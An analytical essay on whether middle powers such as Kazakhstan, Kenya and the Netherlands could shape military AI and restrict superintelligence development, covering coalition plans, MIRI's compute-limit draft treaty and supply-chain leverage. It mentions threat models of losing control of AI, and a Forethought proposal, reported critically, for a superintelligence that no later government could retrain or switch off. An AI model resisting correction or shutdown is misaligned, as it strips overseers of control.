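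Mines are much easier to ban than software. An inspector can count the mines in a depot, and farmers have no use for them. A program that finds tanks can also count cattle, so a ban on owning it would hurt farmers. A drone that waits for an officer's approval to fire may be the same aircraft as one that doesn't, with a different setting. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore have to govern how armies use them, and checking compliance would depend heavily on the armies' own records.

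### Nuclear commitments in Central Asia

The Government of Kazakhstan's *The Path to a Secure Future* (2024) presents the country's nuclear history as a qualification for talks on military AI. When the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,400 strategic warheads were on Kazakh soil, and the last left for Russia in April 1995. Moscow had kept the launch codes, so Kazakhstan could not easily have used the weapons. The United States paid for much of the dismantling, and Washington, London and Moscow gave Kazakhstan written security assurances.

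Kazakhstan influenced the large powers on nuclear arms because part of the Soviet arsenal was on its territory. The START treaty, which cut American and Soviet strategic weapons, could not take effect until Kazakhstan, Belarus and Ukraine had agreed to give up the weapons on their soil. The nearest equivalent today would be a frontier training run at Ekibastuz, but a developer could move its model elsewhere within hours. Surrendering a model would also be much harder to verify than surrendering warheads, which inspectors could count as they left, because the government may still have a copy.

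In 2006 Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and their three Central Asian neighbours signed a treaty making the region a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which took effect in 2009. None of them had nuclear weapons by then, and international inspectors already had access to their nuclear sites, so the promise was easy to keep and to check. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers signed a protocol in 2014 promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the members. All but the United States have ratified it. None of the five reduced its arsenal because of the zone. Kazakhstan went further in 2019 by ratifying the treaty that bans nuclear weapons entirely, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. According to ICAN, the campaign behind that treaty, Kazakhstan said at the close of negotiations that it supported the text because it had "a moral right and a moral obligation" to pursue nuclear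 disarmament.

Kazakhstan also hosts a fuel bank for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 2017. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to run a large power reactor for roughly three years. A country whose normal supply fails for political reasons can buy from it, which gives that country less reason to build an enrichment plant that could also make bomb material. Donors contributed about $150 million and the IAEA owns the uranium, so Kazakhstan mainly had to provide a secure site and a stable legal agreement. The bank was never meant to restrain the large powers, and no country has needed it yet. Sharing an AI model this way would work poorly, because a reactor uses up its fuel, while a government that borrowed the model could copy it and adapt it for weapons.

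Central Asian governments could still try the exchange they made in their nuclear-weapon-free zone. They would renounce weapons that attack people without an officer's approval, and ask the large powers to promise not to use such weapons in the region. The governments would give up little, since none of them depends on such weapons now. The large powers' promise would be hard to enforce. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but the victims of a drone strike near the Kazakh border could not prove that no officer had approved it.

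## Whether a coalition could restrict the development of advanced AI

A state without frontier developers can regulate, buy, host and test AI, but the developer decides whether to train a more capable model. Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, want a coalition of such states to take that decision away from developers. Their paper on how middle powers may prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, makes the strongest claim for these states' influence over development. It does not assume that the United States or China will initially help.

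### How the coalition would work

Conjecture and ControlAI believe that every middle power loses if a superpower builds superintelligence. Their earlier work, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (AI Scenarios, 2025), predicts that a race will end in one of three ways: one superpower permanently dominates everyone else, a superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader, or people lose control of the AI, possibly leading to human extinction.

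A middle power could instead back one superpower and hope for good treatment, a strategy the earlier paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to develop advanced AI first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rival and then leave its smaller partner alone. If each of these had a 70% chance, independently of the others, the wager would succeed about 24% of the time.

No middle power alone can stop the race to develop advanced AI, according to AI Scenarios. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay it by withholding parts of the supply chain for AI chips, but the superpowers would probably have their own supply chains in "a handful of years".

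Members of the coalition would accept inspection and agree on red lines for AI research. They would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider crossed a red line, all members would respond with penalties fixed in advance, rising from tighter export controls to sanctions and economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. Acting together would spread any retaliation across the whole membership.

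The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so they would pay little and provoke no one while the group was weak. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia have about 30% of world GDP but only about 9% of its population. Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Kenya would add less than 1% of GDP and about 2.6% of the population. Adding Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria as well would bring the group just past 20%. India could replace all seven of these countries. Because the rich countries would need populous poorer ones to bring the agreement into force, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Kenya would have some bargaining power.

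Membership would also cost them something. Kenya, for example, would have to restrict ChatGPT despite its popularity there.

Conjecture and ControlAI hope that each new member would give other countries more reason to join, until one superpower joined in order to isolate the other. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent because its members banned trade in CFCs, the chemicals that damage it, with countries that stayed out. But it took effect only after countries with two thirds of world consumption had joined, and the United States supported it from the start. The CFC industry was also much smaller than the AI industry. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a researcher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock value of $4 trillion, and guesses that the AI industry is about thirty times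 larger.

### The agreement that MIRI drafted

For the technical rules, Conjecture and ControlAI point to drafts like the one the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would put the United States and China in charge from the beginning, through an executive council of the two that decides unanimously. Other countries would join later.

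The agreement would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, already exceeds the ceiling.

A limit on computation alone would not stay effective for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would need only 10^24 in a little over four years. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, while allowing narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. The restrictions would last until researchers had a long record of solving problems in alignment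 (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), which could take decades.

MIRI's proposed rules would affect even Kazakhstan's modest national language model. The twelve machines planned for the second stage of KazLLM contain 96 of Nvidia's H100 chips, six times the number that MIRI would allow outside a monitored facility. Doing 16-bit calculations at full speed, they would reach 10^22 operations in about 29 hours. According to MIRI's *Summary*, any run above that number would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors on site. Kazakhstan's government might find that hard to accept, since it built the model to depend less on foreign powers.

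Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They suggest starting with a joint American and Chinese promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure, then exchanging information about large training runs, and only later setting limits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that states may not accept as much monitoring as verification requires, a problem that also troubled plans for international control of atomic energy.

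MIRI argues, against a common objection, that a ban could work even if some countries stayed out. An outsider would need thousands of advanced chips, and members would control almost all the factories that make them. The outsider's existing chips would wear out or become outdated, and members' citizens could not legally work on its projects. Countries that joined would get access to shared computing, and the richer members would pay much of the cost of monitoring, which is heavy for a small economy.

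MIRI's argument works if the countries outside the coalition are small. If Kazakhstan refused to join, the United States could deny it chips, as it already can. If the United States and China refused, the coalition would have to deny chips to the two countries that have the most of them and are home to the companies that design them. The argument therefore gives little support to a coalition of middle powers until at least one superpower has joined.

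### What each state could withhold

The coalition's export controls would matter only if its members made something that American and Chinese developers could not soon get elsewhere. The shares below are rough industry estimates, and the replacement times are judgements based on stocks, spare capacity and how long comparable factories have taken to build.

| State | What it could withhold | World share | Time to replace |
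|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% | Many years, though installed machines keep working |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of the most advanced chips | About 90% | Four or five years for a new factory |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | About 80% | Two to four years; the American firm Micron could cover part at once |
| Japan | Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in chipmaking | About 90% | One to several years, depending on the type |
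| Kazakhstan | Mined uranium | About 40% | Stocks last about two years; new mines take longer |
| Uzbekistan | Mined uranium | About 7% | Months |
| Vietnam | Chip assembly, packaging and testing | About 1% | Months |
| Kenya | Very little | None to speak of | Weeks |

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of these machines had reached China. Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026), in *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, doubt that taking one apart would be enough to copy it. The Dutch government has refused for years to license exports of the machines to China, so it has the legal power to withhold them.

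Withholding ASML's lithography machines from the United States would be harder. ASML makes their light source in San Diego, so Washington could also stop production. Most of Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so a Dutch ban on sales to the United States would barely affect the chip supply unless Taiwan cooperated.

Taiwan could disrupt AI development the most in a short time, because the chip manufacturer TSMC makes almost all AI processors in a few plants. But TSMC announced a factory in Arizona in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so a partial replacement exists. Taiwan also relies on American weapons to deter China, and South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands are treaty allies of the United States, so the states that could withhold the most would risk their own defence by doing so.

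Such a threat can also become less effective once a state has used it. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers. Its firms were making one of the chemicals, high-purity hydrogen fluoride, within about a year, although advanced photoresist took longer. Farrell (2026), in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, warns that all countries become less secure when each tries to exploit its position in a supply chain.

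Kazakhstan's large share of the uranium market gives it little leverage over AI development. American reactor owners buy roughly a quarter of their uranium from Kazakhstan, and reactors produce about 19% of American electricity, so Kazakh uranium fuels about 5% of it. A developer that ran short of nuclear power could use gas-fired power instead. An embargo would raise electricity bills long before it delayed a training run, and Kazakhstan would lose a major export. Kazakhstan also refines tantalum, which chipmakers use in small amounts, but several other countries refine it too.

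Vietnam has limited control over the chip factories on its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements. They link Vietnam's own firms to one element and activity on Vietnamese territory to four, including chip packaging. They caution that neither kind of link shows that the government has control. If Vietnam interfered with a foreign packaging plant, the owner could move work to Malaysia, which has a much larger share of the industry. Kenya could forbid its residents to label data for American developers, but the developers would hire people in other countries.

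### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht respects Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what success would require, but thinks no government would agree to it. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that the rest of the world can no longer govern American developers. He says European data protection rules spread because officials wrote them quietly and companies had adapted before politicians paid attention, whereas AI now gets attention from the start. When a European rule becomes a real burden, a developer can ask the US administration to put pressure on Brussels, whether or not its engineers could limit the required changes to Europe. This argument is stronger against market rules than against the coalition, whose designers expect open conflict and plan for retaliation.

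Leicht also thinks the attempt harms the cause of AI safety. In the United States, opponents can dismiss safety measures as "European-style" attempts to regulate American companies from abroad. Elsewhere, officials stop trusting advisers who ask them to use scarce bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world. Conjecture and ControlAI would reply that preventing superintelligence is in each country's own interest, because its sovereignty and perhaps its survival depend on it. Officials who accept that argument will see the coalition as self-defence, but few governments have said anything similar.

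The declarations of autumn 2026, which came after Leicht's article, allow a partial test of its argument. Leaders of about twenty countries signed the Call for Control, so demanding safeguards from foreign developers has not become too embarrassing for a president or prime minister. Any damage that foreign pressure did to the safety cause in Washington did not prevent the White House Accord eight days later. But Trump rejected any international scheme the day after the Call, and neither the Call nor the Paris declaration commits anyone to withhold chips, minerals or market access. Leicht was probably too pessimistic about the harm to leaders' reputations, but nothing in the declarations suggests that these governments would accept the losses a confrontation could bring.

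Leicht would rather have safety advocates work on resilience and deployment. Criminals may use AI against middle powers early, because these countries are rich enough to be worth attacking and often slow to prepare. A government that cannot regulate the models still has good reason to pay for better defences. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

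Scher and colleagues doubt that defence is enough. Some weapons, perhaps including biological ones, may be much easier to use than to defend against, and defenders might need years to catch up. Better cyber-defence would also do little against a superintelligence that had escaped human control. Leicht's advice makes sense for an official who thinks superintelligence is decades away, but one who expects it within five years and sees a serious chance of losing control has reason to look for a way to stop it, even if success is unlikely.

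### Whether members would stay

Leicht's strongest objection is that the plan has "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". The United States could break up the coalition by offering each member a separate deal. It has already considered making partners choose sides. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*, writes that the State Department's draft letter to partner countries turns Pax Silica into a loyalty test.

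The government can also withdraw access to models, as it did in June 2026. That order came less than two weeks after Anthropic had extended access to Claude Mythos to fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al., 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*), and the government later reversed it. A coalition member could expect to lose access for longer.

A rough calculation shows which members would be hardest to keep. A state should stay if *d* × *V* + *P* is greater than *R*, where *d* is how much its departure would reduce the coalition's chance of success, *V* is what success is worth to it, *P* is the penalty for leaving and *R* is the reward for leaving.

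For Kazakhstan, *R* might be the $1.65 billion a year that it could earn from the 55,000 planned chips that probably still need American approval. Its departure would hardly matter to the coalition, so *d* might be a tenth of a percentage point. Without a penalty, success would have to be worth $1.65 trillion to Kazakhstan, more than five times its GDP, to justify even one year's loss. If the Netherlands' departure cut the chance of success by 20 percentage points and staying cost it $30 billion a year, about ASML's annual sales, success would need to be worth only $150 billion to the Netherlands.

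One of the coalition paper's authors, answering a critic online, accepted that the critic had a good point about American pressure on individual members, which the first version of the plan had not dealt with. The author suggested very heavy penalties for defecting. The EU buys tens of billions of dollars' worth of Kazakh oil a year, so it could penalize Kazakhstan heavily by stopping those purchases. But that would hurt European drivers too, and Kazakhstan might prefer not to join a group that threatened it.

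The author also argued that leaders who truly fear superintelligence would be hard to tempt. If they believe that the best case is American domination of their country, no trade deal is worth leaving the coalition for. This belief makes *V* enormous. Suppose Kazakh leaders expected to lose everything if the coalition failed, and valued that loss at thirty years of GDP, or about $9 trillion. Staying would then be worth $9 billion to them, enough to cover a little over five years of lost rent. Fear could keep even a minor member in the coalition for a while, but all the governments would have to share it, and keep sharing it after elections.

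*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can serve a superpower's own interest, contrary to critics who say that each superpower would keep developing AI even if both would be better off stopping. Whether it does depends on such things as the size of the winner's advantage and how uncertain each side is. The paper finds little room for a moratorium at present, but also signs that this is changing. If it is right, a coalition might only have to make the race slightly less worthwhile.

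Secret projects would still be a danger. When a ControlAI employee argued for a global ban in *The three filters*, a reader objected that the ban would reward whoever broke it in secret. The employee replied that governments aware of the danger would work hard to find such projects, and conceded that a ban might work for only a few decades, which would give time to find a better solution.

Timing is the plan's other weakness, as Conjecture and ControlAI recognise. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close, it may accept complete economic isolation for a chance to win the race to build it. The coalition would therefore have to form before the danger was obvious, when fewer governments would be frightened enough to join.

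### Using the same leverage for smaller aims

Most analysts favour using the middle powers' leverage to secure access to advanced AI. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026) describes how allied democracies could build their own frontier model for about $500 billion over four years. If the United States tried to stop them, they could threaten to restrict supplies of Dutch chipmaking machines and Korean memory until it agreed to share chips. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, and prefers deals in which countries host data centres for American companies and get equal access to their models.

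Leicht points out that a pause on AI development applied equally would hurt the United States more than China, which is still catching up in chips. Leicht would instead ban closed loops in which AI systems improve their successors too quickly for governments to monitor.

Winter-Levy and colleagues also think it is valuable for a country to hold a position in the supply chain. They sort possible futures by how fast AI advances and how much better the best models are than cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States has both the means and the motive to restrict access, so a country that supplies something essential is much safer. If open-weight models stay close behind, Uzbekistan could manage well without such a position.

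The four routes in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* suit different countries:

- **Specialise.** A country becomes hard to replace in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands did with ASML. This takes large investments, and foreign buyers may take the result. Google bought the British company DeepMind in 2014, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain.
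- **Align.** A country commits to one superpower in return for access, as the United Arab Emirates did with the United States. It gets advanced technology quickly but has little recourse if its patron changes its mind. Kazakhstan's chip agreements have taken it some way along this route.
- **Share.** Several countries pool money, rules and purchasing, as the EU does. This makes it harder to isolate any one of them, but works only if they trust each other and can enforce what they agree.
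- **Hedge.** A country uses several suppliers and keeps the ability to switch. Japan can afford the engineers this requires. Kenya would struggle to, although open-weight models make it easier.

Sharing is the route closest to the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, but Chatham House's reason for it is to make members harder to coerce, not to stop anyone else's research. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) similarly concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China alone, but that together they can preserve a meaningful choice of technology. Gideon Rachman is more sceptical in The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). He argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent on the two leaders and that AI will make this worse.

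Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, comes closer to asking for influence over development. It recommends that middle powers first keep as much economic and military leverage as possible. They could host data centres in return for guaranteed access, invest in AI companies, and support the United States abroad while keeping China as a believable alternative supplier. The underlying threat is to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The advice is aimed at countries such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, rather than countries like Kenya that have no chips to redirect.

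They would then use that leverage to insist that any American superintelligence refuse to help crush other countries. This would directly influence development, because the developer would have to train the model differently. The United States might agree, since it could still grow rich and defend itself. But the promise would bind the country only if no later government could retrain, replace or switch off the model. Forethought admits that this means permanently handing some power to an AI, which Americans might consider insane, and that outsiders could hardly verify the arrangement. It also warns that middle powers will lose more leverage the longer they wait.

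A Canadian-led coalition would have the more modest aim of setting guardrails for AI companies independently of both superpowers. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports on a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026 to discuss the International AI Safety Report. The report's chair, the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, urged Canada and its allies to work together. One adviser at the meeting said that nothing would happen if Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a pause in AI development, so Canada needed partners. Another participant had met staff at American developers who were worried about the pace of development and wanted middle powers to act. Such staff could be useful allies because they know what a company could change and how quickly.

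Canada would bring Bengio's reputation, its own evaluation institute and good relations with most of the possible members, but it has no equivalent of ASML. In October Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urged Britain instead to help advance cooperation. Carney may not want Canada to lead. At the G7 summit in the same week as the Ottawa meeting, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a coalition led by the United States, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one.
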